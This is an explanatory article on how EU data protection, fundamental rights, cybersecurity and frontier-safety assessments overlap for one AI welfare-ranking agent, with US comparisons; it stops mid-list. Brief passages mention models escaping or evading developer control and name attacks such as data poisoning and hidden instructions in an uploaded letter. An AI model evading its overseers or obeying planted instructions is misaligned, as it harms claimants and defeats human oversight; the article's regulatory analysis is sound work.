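# Overlapping AI assessments: data protection, fundamental rights, cybersecurity and frontier safety, and whether to consolidate them

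## What the assessments are and why consolidating them is disputed

In the European Union, one artificial intelligence (AI) system may have to pass several risk assessments under separate laws. Different rules cover its use of personal data, its effect on fundamental rights, its resistance to attack and, for the most capable models, the risk that they could cause or enable a catastrophe. Each set of rules, or assessment regime, specifies who must assess which risks, when, by what method and for which authority. The regimes were developed separately, but they often require the same facts about a system. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about how far to consolidate them. Consolidation can mean anything from sharing facts between assessments to placing them all under one authority.

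Most of the terms come from two EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 governs personal data, and the AI Act of 2024 governs AI systems and the models inside them. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. In *EU AI Act*, a guide for privacy professionals, Fazlioglu (2026) describes the AI Act as product safety law that also takes individual rights into account, and the GDPR as a law that protects rights directly.

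### What a risk assessment does in law

The assessor describes a planned activity, identifies the harms it could cause, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and chooses measures to reduce it. The assessor then judges whether the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is acceptable, and keeps a record of the whole process that an authority can check. *Article 3* of the AI Act similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity.

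The Article 29 Working Party, which advised the EU on data protection until 2018, gives the example in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) of an organisation that wants to store personal data on laptops. Full disk encryption, careful key management, access controls and secure backups all lower the risk. The organisation can go ahead without consulting the data protection authority if it concludes that these measures lower the risk enough, but it must consult the authority first if the residual risk stays high. The Working Party counts a residual risk as too high when people may never recover from the consequences, such as a threat to their lives, or when the harm is plainly going to happen, for example because a well-known security hole hasn't been patched.

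The organisation must keep and update the record whether or not it consults the authority, but it does not have to publish it. Assessors usually repeat the steps because a new safeguard can change the likelihood or severity of other harms. An organisation that skips a required assessment or does it wrongly risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

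The organisation that wants to proceed often also decides whether the risk is acceptable, and an authority may read the assessment record much later or not at all. The record's layout therefore matters more than it usually does for paperwork, because a later reader has little chance of spotting a risk that the assessor left out.

### Providers, deployers, models and systems

Suppose a city welfare office uses software to rank benefit applications and flag some for closer inspection. A software company built the tool on a large language model that it licenses from an AI developer. The AI Act gives each organisation a role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. The AI developer is therefore the provider of the model, the software company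 is the provider of the system, and the welfare office is the deployer. An organisation that builds a tool for its own use can hold both roles.

An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks competently, and other companies can build it into many different products. An AI system is the model together with its interface, its instructions, the data it draws on and its links to other software. Danger can come from the model or from other parts of the system. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon may bring that ability into every system that contains it, unless safeguards block it. If a welfare office's system ranks benefit applicants unfairly, the cause may lie entirely in the office's old case files, and testing the model alone would not reveal it.

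### The four kinds of assessment

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) protects the people whose personal data an organisation processes. Article 35 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires one where the processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which in the example is the welfare office. The controller must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned and set out measures against those risks. The necessity test covers more than risk, since a controller could secure a database perfectly and still have no good reason to keep it. The DPIA comes from privacy law, but the Working Party also counts freedom of speech, freedom of movement and protection from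 discrimination among the rights at stake.

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) examines how a high-risk AI system may affect people's fundamental rights, whether or not the system uses personal data. High-risk uses are those that can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring among them. From 2 December 2027, certain deployers must complete a FRIA before they use the system. They must then send the results to a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks products on sale, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The FRIA developed from human rights due diligence, the practice by which organisations identify, prevent and account for the harm they do to people's rights. *Fundamental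 Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) follows this development up to the AI Act, starting with the principles on business and human rights that the United Nations adopted. Older impact assessments dealt with one right or a group of related rights, such as data protection or equality, according to the *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), whereas a FRIA covers every right the system may affect.

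A cybersecurity assessment checks that a system resists attack and tampering, to protect both the system and everyone who depends on it. This kind of assessment comes from product and network security. The Cyber Resilience Act requires security from the makers of digital products, and the NIS2 Directive requires it from organisations that run essential or important services. The AI Act also requires providers to keep high-risk systems accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. The IAPP's *EU Digital Laws* (2026) presents this duty alongside the GDPR's own security rule. For the welfare tool, an assessor would check whether an outsider could copy the database, corrupt the training data or mislead the model with instructions hidden in an uploaded letter. The Working Party notes that information security generally considers risk to the organisation, while a DPIA considers risk to the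 people whose data is processed.

A frontier safety assessment examines whether a developer's most capable models could cause or enable catastrophic harm, such as by helping an attacker make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. It protects the public, including people who never use the model. Developers carry out the assessment themselves. It began as company policy in 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published voluntary frameworks that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. The AI Act later required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice gives them a way to comply. Under the Code, a developer must write a Safety and Security Framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the framework must name who in the company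 is responsible for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Legible and catastrophic risks

A legible risk is easy to describe, measure and document because there are precedents, data and accepted methods. For example, a leak of benefit applicants' records is legible because authorities have files on many earlier leaks, security staff know the usual causes, and an assessor can list the standard remedies. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death, very large economic loss or lasting loss of human control, usually with a low or unknown probability. The AI Act's "systemic risk" is broader and includes significant effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that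 can spread at scale through the products that use a model.

Harms that are easy to measure can still be serious. A family that wrongly loses a benefit may lose its home. Catastrophic risks are partly measurable, since a developer can test how well a model answers questions about dangerous viruses. But past records cannot provide the probability that such answers will lead to an attack with mass casualties.

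### The dispute

Supporters of consolidation argue first that the assessments duplicate work. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, found that uses of AI that require a FRIA often require a DPIA too, although the two differ in scope, procedure and supervision. They also found overlap between the security requirements of the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, and in the duty to report incidents under NIS2. They consider many of these duties reasonable in isolation but see a problem when all of them apply to the same company for the same product, which may hurt small firms more than multinationals. Graux and colleagues recommend that authorities soon start recognising assessments made under one another's rules, and that the EU review its digital law in the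 long term with a view to consolidating it.

Separate assessments can also leave gaps. If an attacker altered the welfare tool's training data so that it flagged applicants from one district, the security assessor might treat this only as a data integrity problem, while the rights assessor might assume that the tool works as its maker intended. Neither would examine the discrimination caused by the attack. Outside AI, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Companies must live up to their human rights, climate and environmental responsibilities* (2026) reports that many companies deal with human rights and environmental risks separately or not at all, even though environmental damage harms people's rights. The agency wants companies to address both together. This is a fair argument for assessing closely connected risks together, but it is weaker evidence that separation causes the failures,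 since some of these companies had not addressed the risks at all.

The case against consolidation concerns crowding out, in which one risk gets less attention, effort or weight because it is assessed alongside another. This can happen in a combined assessment, a single document or procedure meant to satisfy several regimes, because assessors and reviewers have limited time and patience, and the risks that are easiest to document use them up. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form for data protection and fundamental rights, has separate headings for children's data, crime data, data transfers, storage limitation, accuracy, and the rights of access, rectification and erasure. Each heading corresponds to a known legal duty, and a competent assessor can fill it in. If someone added a heading for loss of human control, assessors would have far less law and practice to draw on, and a busy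 one might write only a paragraph. A reader could easily mistake the length of each part for the size of the danger. Where a form requires a numerical likelihood, the assessor would have to invent one or leave the risk out.

There is little direct evidence from AI on either side. The European Commission estimated that its Digital Omnibus proposals of November 2025 could save at least €1 billion a year in administrative costs, but that estimate covers a whole package on data, privacy, cybersecurity and AI, so it doesn't show how much joining the assessments would save. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026), in *A Digital Omnibus*, another study for the European Parliament, ask for clearer evidence for each major change and urge legislators to distinguish measures that only remove duplication from those that change how safeguards work. Crowding out also remains largely a prediction for AI.

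### One document, one method, one authority

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "consolidation", which people use for three different changes.

Using one document means recording the facts and findings in a single file. The law does not require this even within one regime. The European Banking Federation (EBF, 2026) pointed out to regulators that a DPIA may consist of several separately kept documents, and asked that banks be allowed to refer to their security files and FRIAs instead of copying them. A FRIA complements a DPIA but does not replace it, so a joint file must still meet the separate duties under both laws.

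Using a single method means rating every risk on the same scale and applying the same rule for what is acceptable. Assessments can share a form without sharing a method. When the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted a DPIA template in April 2026, its *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) made clear that organisations could keep their own methods of risk analysis. Merging methods is harder than merging forms because the scores may measure different things. If a thief takes a hospital laptop that holds one patient's psychiatric notes, the hospital may rate the loss as 1 out of 5 for its own operations, while for the patient it could be a 5, and an average of 3 would be wrong for both.

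Having one authority means a single body receives the assessments, checks them and enforces the rules. The welfare office answers to a data protection authority for its DPIA and, once the FRIA duty applies, will answer to a market surveillance authority for its FRIA, although some countries give both jobs to the same body. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developer of the model. A single place to submit assessments would leave this division in place. The Digital Omnibus proposals include a single entry point for incident reports, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, but Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė report doubts about how much it would help while each law keeps its own thresholds and definitions. A country could also give one authority all the assessments while each assessment keeps its own method.

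### Why look at environmental and financial regulation

Governments have tried these changes in other fields, and researchers have studied the results. In environmental policy, some governments merged the assessment of ecological damage into broader appraisals that also cover social and economic effects. This is close to using one document, and sometimes one method. In finance, the United Kingdom placed banks, insurers and investment firms under one supervisor, the Financial Services Authority, and broke it up in 2013 after the banking crisis. Banks have also tried to express many kinds of risk as a single figure.

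Environmental assessors and financial supervisors had to deal with rare, severe dangers alongside routine ones, often in the same file or under the same supervisor. People writing a combined AI assessment would face much the same task. The comparison is limited, however, because ecologists can count a fish population every year and banks can count bad loans, while no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

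## Establishing which assessments one system must pass

Suppose a European city wants an AI agent to rank welfare claims so that staff know which to check first. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself. This one opens each claim, compares it with other records and scores it. A frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable models, built the agent on its own model and sells it to public authorities for this purpose. The developer is therefore the provider of both the model and the system, and the city is the deployer.

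To tell which assessments apply, the city and the developer need to know what the agent is for, whose data it uses, whether it runs on the city's computers or the developer's, when the developer first sold it in the EU, and how much computing power went into training the model.

### The city's data protection impact assessment

The DPIA comes first because the duty to do one already applies. Article 35 of the GDPR always requires one for, among other cases, a systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Ranking claimants fits this description if the score determines whose benefit the city investigates and perhaps stops. Even if a check is not yet a decision about anyone's benefit, that would be a poor reason to skip the DPIA, because the general test of high risk still applies to a system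 that scores people who depend on the money.

The duty falls on the city, as the controller, even if all the data sits on the developer's servers. The city must ask its data protection officer for advice and finish the DPIA before it feeds real claims into the agent, even in a pilot, because that also counts as processing.

The national or regional data protection authority supervises the city. The city keeps the DPIA and has to consult the authority only if a high risk remains. The authority then has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more in complex cases, so a city that expects to consult should allow for more than three months. Each country decides whether authorities can fine its public bodies under the GDPR for a missing DPIA. A city may worry more about an order to stop processing, which would shut down the agent.

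### Whether the agent is high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties in this example depend on whether the agent is a high-risk system. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the Act, lists among the high-risk uses systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

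The Act's exemption for some listed systems would not cover the agent, even if it only puts claims in order and a member of staff makes every decision. The exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a later assessment. It never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring named claimants by how likely their claims are to be wrong is profiling. The list also makes an exception for fraud detection in its entry on credit scoring, but not in its entry on public benefits.

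The city should plan on the agent being high-risk, because a welfare office checks claims to find benefits to reduce or reclaim. The wording leaves some room to argue that choosing claims to check is not the same as evaluating eligibility, but a developer that takes this view must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database before selling it.

If the city instead bought a general office agent and set it up to rank claims, Article 25 would make the city the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original developer would normally have to hand over technical documentation and describe known failures, but not if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. A city should therefore check the agent's stated purpose before it signs the contract.

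### The city's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires a FRIA from public bodies and from private companies that provide public services. It also covers deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The city is a public body, so it must complete the FRIA before first using the agent, update it when the facts change, and send the completed template to the national market surveillance authority.

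The template is not final yet. The European Commission published a draft on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. It also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on their own systems. It plans to turn the final version into an automated online tool. A city can start collecting the facts now because the draft follows the structure of Article 27.

The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027, but if the developer put the agent on the EU market before then, they apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities also have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the relevant date is when the first system of the same type and model was sold. If the developer sold its first copy in June 2027 and never changed the design, a city that began using the agent in 2028 could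 argue that it had until August 2030 to complete the FRIA.

Relying on that would be risky. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", meaning a change the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Developers often replace the model inside an agent, and a replacement could easily meet this test. The same rights are also at stake before and after the deadline, so a city has good reason to do the FRIA early.

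The city sends the full FRIA to the authority. Before using the agent, it must also register its use in the public EU database, with summaries of the FRIA's findings and of the DPIA. The AI Act thus requires the city to publish a summary of the DPIA, which the GDPR lets it keep private. The city must not use the agent if it finds that the developer has not registered it.

Osborne Clarke's text shows that Article 99 sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of a list of duties, but the list omits Article 27, which requires the FRIA. Each country therefore has to set its own penalty for a missing FRIA and decide how far it will fine public bodies. The duty to register a summary of the FRIA comes under Article 26, which is on the list, so the Act sets a fine for failing to register the summary but none specifically for failing to carry out the assessment.

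### The developer's duties for the agent

The developer must show, through a conformity assessment before it puts the agent on the market, that the agent meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which range from risk management to human oversight. For systems that deal with benefits, the developer carries out this assessment itself, without an outside body. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking required for sale in the EU, and registers the agent.

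The declaration and the instructions for use go into the EU database. The technical documentation does not, but the developer must keep it for ten years and give it to authorities that ask. The fine for breaching these duties is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The dates are the same as for the FRIA, including the exception for older systems.

To complete both of its own assessments, the city needs the developer's account of the agent's accuracy, limits and known risks. The Act obliges the developer to supply this in its instructions for use, but only from December 2027, and the DPIA is due before the agent receives its first claim. A city that starts earlier in 2027 should use its contract to require the developer to provide this information.

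### Cybersecurity for installed software and cloud services

How the developer delivers the agent largely determines which cybersecurity law applies. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software the developer sells to be installed on the city's computers, along with other products that connect to a device or network. Before sale, the maker must assess the product's cybersecurity risks and meet the law's security requirements. These duties start on 11 December 2027, and products put on the market before then are covered only if they are substantially modified.

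The duty to report problems began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also covers older products. The maker must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. National market surveillance authorities enforce the law and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The maker keeps its risk assessment in the technical documentation and doesn't have to publish it.

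If city staff use the agent through a web browser and it runs on the developer's servers, it is a cloud service, and the NIS2 Directive applies if the developer is medium-sized or large. The directive requires providers to manage the security of their whole service, with measures that senior management approves, so there is no separate assessment for each product. Governments had until October 2024 to pass national laws putting the directive into effect, but many were late.

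A cloud provider answers to the cybersecurity authority in the country where it has its main EU establishment, which may not be the city's country. For large providers, national law must allow fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Countries can also apply NIS2 to local government, so the city should check whether it has duties of its own.

Many products are partly installed and partly remote. If the city installs a program that cannot work without the developer's servers, the Cyber Resilience Act also covers the remote part that the developer built. NIS2 may still apply to the developer as a cloud provider. In either case, the AI Act adds its own security requirement for high-risk systems, although compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can count towards it.

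### The model underneath

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, whatever products they end up in. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities or reach. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model still poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

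The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before that first date. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

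The Commission publishes a list of these models but not the assessments. Developers that follow the Code of Practice send their safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office. They publish summaries only where doing so helps assess or reduce the risks.

The city has no part in any of this and no right to see the result. The Act requires the provider of a model to give information to companies that build systems on it, but here the developer built the system too, so the information stays inside the company. The developer may also have assessed the model months before anyone thought of using it for welfare claims.

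### Who supervises the city and who supervises the developer

The European Union redrew this division in its 2026 amendments to Article 75. The AI Office now has sole responsibility under the AI Act for a system when one provider or corporate group developed both the system and its general-purpose model. National authorities still supervise some of these systems, including those in critical infrastructure, products covered by their own safety laws, and many systems from police forces and banks. Welfare systems are not among these exceptions, so the AI Office supervises the developer for both the agent and the model.

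The AI Office's power over deployers is much narrower, covering only those that are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. The city is neither, so the national market surveillance authority still supervises its FRIA and its other duties as a deployer. If an independent software company had built the agent on the developer's model, the national authority would also supervise that company, and the AI Office would supervise only the model.

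If the national authority reads the city's FRIA and suspects that the agent flags single parents too often because of how the developer built it, the authority can act against the city but not against the developer. Instead, it has to send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The AI Office in turn needs the national authority's assistance when an investigation involves access to a public authority's data or AI system.

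Incident reports also take different routes. The city must report a serious incident to the developer and the national authority. The developer reports to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the developer or its representative is based. If that is another country, the city's own authority depends mainly on the city's report.

The AI Office has stronger penalty powers than Article 99 gives national authorities. It can fine the organisations it supervises for breaching any duty that applies to them, including duties that Article 99 does not list. It can also impose daily payments to force a company to cooperate. If the developer used its own agent to run a public service, it could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for not carrying out a FRIA, while the city's penalty for the same breach would depend on national law.

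The change in Article 75 covers only duties under the AI Act. The data protection authority still supervises the DPIA, and national authorities still enforce the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2.

### The same agent in the United States

If the developer sells the agent to a city in California, most of the duties fall on the developer, and few concern the welfare claims.

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on risk assessments and cybersecurity audits that took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to businesses above set size thresholds, so they do not cover cities. A business must assess its risks before it sells personal data, processes sensitive data or uses automated tools for significant decisions. The rules count decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare as significant but do not list public benefits. A developer that handles claims only on the city's behalf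 probably does not have to assess the ranking either. It would still have to assess some of its own uses of personal data, including some kinds of model training.

Businesses have until 31 December 2027 to complete the assessment for activities that began before 2026. They must file summary information by 1 April 2028 and provide the full assessment if the regulator asks. The cybersecurity audit applies to businesses that handle large amounts of personal data or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing it. Those with revenue above $100 million must finish the first audit by 1 April 2028, and smaller businesses have one or two more years. Audited businesses file only a certificate of completion. Penalties are about $2,700 for each violation, or $8,000 if it is intentional, and can add up when a violation affects many people.

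California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses catastrophic risk from models trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so the EU rules can cover a model that SB 53 does not. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve specified dangers, such as a model helping to make weapons or evading its developer's control.

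Under SB 53, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and places similar duties on large developers. They must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

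In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but a court or Congress can block them. An assessor should therefore check for recent rulings and federal legislation before relying on these dates.

The White House has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 it announced an accord with AI companies and an executive order. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external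 auditor* names the six companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Each company now has until 31 December 2026 to set up an internal team that monitors the safety of its models and to hire an outside auditor to do the same. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing a deadline. The accord applies to the example only if the developer is one of the six companies, and the auditors will examine the developer's models, not how a city treats claimants.

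### The duties side by side

The table applies these rules to the welfare agent. Where the table gives both a sum and a percentage of worldwide turnover, the higher is normally the limit.

| Duty | Who must act | When | Who supervises | Filed or published | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 35 (DPIA) | City | Now, before processing starts | Data protection authority | City keeps it; public summary once the AI Act's registration duty applies | €10 million or 2%; national law decides for public bodies |
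| AI Act Article 27 (FRIA) | City | Before first use, from 2 December 2027; some older systems by 2 August 2030 | National market surveillance authority | Filed with the authority; public summary | National law decides |
| AI Act high-risk duties | Developer | Before sale, from 2 December 2027; some older systems by 2 August 2030 | AI Office | Declaration and instructions in the EU database | €15 million or 3% |
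| Cyber Resilience Act (installed software) | Developer | Reporting since 11 September 2026; other duties from 11 December 2027 | National market surveillance authority | Technical documentation on request | €15 million or 2.5% |
| NIS2 (cloud service) | Developer, and the city in some countries | Now, under national law | National cybersecurity authority | Incident reports filed | At least €10 million or 2% for large providers |
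| AI Act Article 55 (model) | Developer | Since 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 | AI Office | Reports to the AI Office under the Code | €15 million or 3% |
| California risk assessment | Developer, for its own uses of data | Before new uses; existing uses by 31 December 2027 | California's privacy regulator | Summary information filed | About $8,000 per intentional violation |
| California cybersecurity audit | Developer | First audit by 1 April 2028 for the largest businesses | California's privacy regulator | Certificate filed | About $8,000 per intentional violation |
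| SB 53 | Developer | Since 1 January 2026 | California Attorney General | Framework and model reports published | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Developer | From 1 January 2027 | New York Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | Framework published | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Developer, if it signed | Auditor by 31 December 2026; further steps in January 2027 | White House task force | No legal duty to file | None |

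The duties fall on different organisations at different times. If the European city starts using the agent in spring 2027, it needs a DPIA before the agent handles its first claim, and the developer may have assessed the model long before that. The FRIA and the developer's conformity assessment could follow as late as August 2030. In California, none of the laws in the table requires the city to assess how the agent affects claimants.

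## Comparing what each assessment examines and leaves out

The city and the frontier developer must each describe what they are assessing, look for the harm it could do and decide whether to go ahead. But the city examines how its own welfare office will use the agent, while the developer tests a model that may also run inside thousands of other products. A security assessor looks for ways to break into the agent or tamper with it. These differences determine which findings assessors can reuse from each other's work and which harms each is likely to miss.

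### The data protection impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires four elements in every DPIA, starting with a systematic description of the processing and its purposes. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2024) lists 18 kinds of information that a controller needs. They include the people and data involved, who receives the data, how long the controller keeps it, the legal basis for using it, and any scoring or profiling. The city would have to trace a claim from the claimant's form, through the records the agent compares it with, to the score on a caseworker's screen.

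The city must then assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. Pandit and Rintamäki take their definitions from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Processing is necessary if it achieves its goal and intrudes less on people than the alternatives. Proportionality also requires a logical link between the measure and a legitimate aim. The city could compare the agent with checking a random sample of claims, or only those where reported income doesn't match tax records. If either simpler method found nearly as many errors, the city would struggle to justify the agent.

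The third element is the risk to people's rights and freedoms. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines give three examples: illegitimate access to data, unwanted changes to it, and its disappearance. For each risk, the assessor identifies the source, the threats that could lead to it, the effects on people, and how likely and severe those effects are. The three examples suit a database better than a scoring system. A claimant may suffer most from a score that the agent calculated as intended from accurate data, so the assessor has to add that risk to the list.

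Finally, the city sets out measures against each risk. It might remove nationality from the data, delete scores after a few months, or require caseworkers to write down their own reasons before opening an investigation. If a high risk remains, the authority that the city consults can give advice or forbid the processing.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Osborne Clarke's text of Article 27(1) contains six elements. Applied to the welfare agent, they require the city to:

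- describe the process in which it will use the agent, from the arrival of a claim to the decision to investigate;
- state how long and how often it will use the agent, for example every night for two years;
- identify the people and groups that the agent is likely to affect, who may include a claimant's children as well as the claimant;
- identify the specific risks of harm to them, such as missed rent after a wrongly stopped payment, taking into account what the developer has disclosed;
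- describe how staff will oversee the agent, in line with the developer's instructions;
- set out what it will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible inside the city and how people can complain.

The last element covers what happens once a risk has materialised. Apart from human oversight, Article 27 doesn't list measures to prevent the harm, whereas a DPIA must include them. The article also doesn't expressly require a test of necessity or set a level of risk above which the system can't be used. Pandit and Rintamäki describe the final step as judging the remaining risk and, where applicable, obtaining authorisation. But Article 27 only requires the city to notify the authority, so the city could report a serious risk of discrimination and start using the agent without breaching that article.

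Other rules could still stop it. Discrimination is unlawful whatever the FRIA concludes. Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend a system and inform the authority if the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

Much of the evidence has to come from the developer's instructions, but these need to include the agent's performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". The city may therefore need to run the agent on old claims and compare the groups' error rates itself. The European Union's 2026 amendments make this easier by letting deployers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Deployers may do so only where it is strictly necessary and no other data would work, and they must delete the data afterwards.

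In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's existing assessment. A second city could copy the description of the agent, but copying the error rates would be unwise, since its claimants and records may differ. A FRIA isn't required for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, such as a system that controls the safety of a city's water supply.

### What a FRIA can reuse from a DPIA

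Pandit and Rintamäki compared the information that a DPIA and a FRIA require. In earlier work with colleagues, they found that 22 of the AI Act's 25 listed high-risk uses require a DPIA and that the other three may require one. Most organisations that must do a FRIA will therefore already have a DPIA, or will be writing one at the same time.

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) can share more of the system description than of any other part. Both need the system's purposes, the data and people involved, the scale and place of use, any profiling, the quality of the data and the existing safeguards. Only the DPIA covers the legal basis for processing. The FRIA may also have to cover non-personal data, how the provider trained and tested the system, how staff operate it, and what changes the provider plans.

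The two risk analyses overlap less. Both consider likelihood and severity, so an assessor can use similar steps, but the laws describe the consequences differently. The GDPR's rules on compensation refer to "material or non-material damage", while the AI Act refers to risks of harm. Pandit and Rintamäki also consider the DPIA broader in the rights it covers, which extend beyond fundamental rights. They find its safeguards narrower because the measures named in the GDPR mostly keep data confidential, intact and available, while the AI Act adds human oversight, accuracy and the management of training data.

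The city can also use information from the FRIA in the DPIA. If it works out for the FRIA how to explain the agent's scores to claimants, it can list that explanation as a safeguard in the DPIA. Pandit and Rintamäki therefore suggest that organisations can do both assessments at once, as well as one after the other.

The study compares legal texts. Its authors call the comparison preliminary and didn't test it on completed assessments. Some items on their FRIA list come from the technical documentation that providers keep for authorities, which a deployer may never see. Article 27 itself requires less than the list includes. The study also predates the 2026 amendments, which expressly allow a deployer to refer to parts of its DPIA in the FRIA or copy them into it. This change fits the finding that an assessor can reuse descriptions but has to judge the risks again.

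### The cybersecurity assessment

Security assessors usually begin with threat modelling. They list what is worth protecting, who might attack it and how, and look for the weakest points. For the welfare agent, the things to protect are claimants' records, the agent's instructions and its logs. An attacker could get in through the login page, an uploaded document, a software update or a code library from another company.

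The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't prescribe this method, but it requires a risk assessment based on the product's purpose, foreseeable use and operating environment. The manufacturer uses that assessment to decide how the Act's essential requirements apply. These requirements include secure default settings, access control, encryption where appropriate, protection against tampering, and the ability to keep essential functions running during an attack. When it goes on sale, the product must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities.

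After the sale, the maker must still keep a list of the product's software components, test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and give outsiders a way to report new ones. It must normally provide free security updates for at least five years, or for as long as customers are likely to use the product if that is shorter.

Article 15 of the AI Act also covers attacks that are specific to AI. Data poisoning manipulates the training data, while model poisoning corrupts a ready-made component that the developer builds on. Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make the model err, such as a letter with hidden instructions. Confidentiality attacks extract secret information, which could include claimants' details from the training data. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks and to flaws in the model itself.

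A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements is deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Under the European Union's amendments, this applies only as far as the product's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act's general list of requirements applies to almost all products with software and doesn't mention poisoned training data. An assessor who relies on the declaration should therefore check that someone tested for AI-specific attacks.

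### The frontier safety assessment under the EU Code

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice sets out the most detailed procedure of the four. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

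The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the full text, lists four systemic risks that every developer under the chapter must assess:

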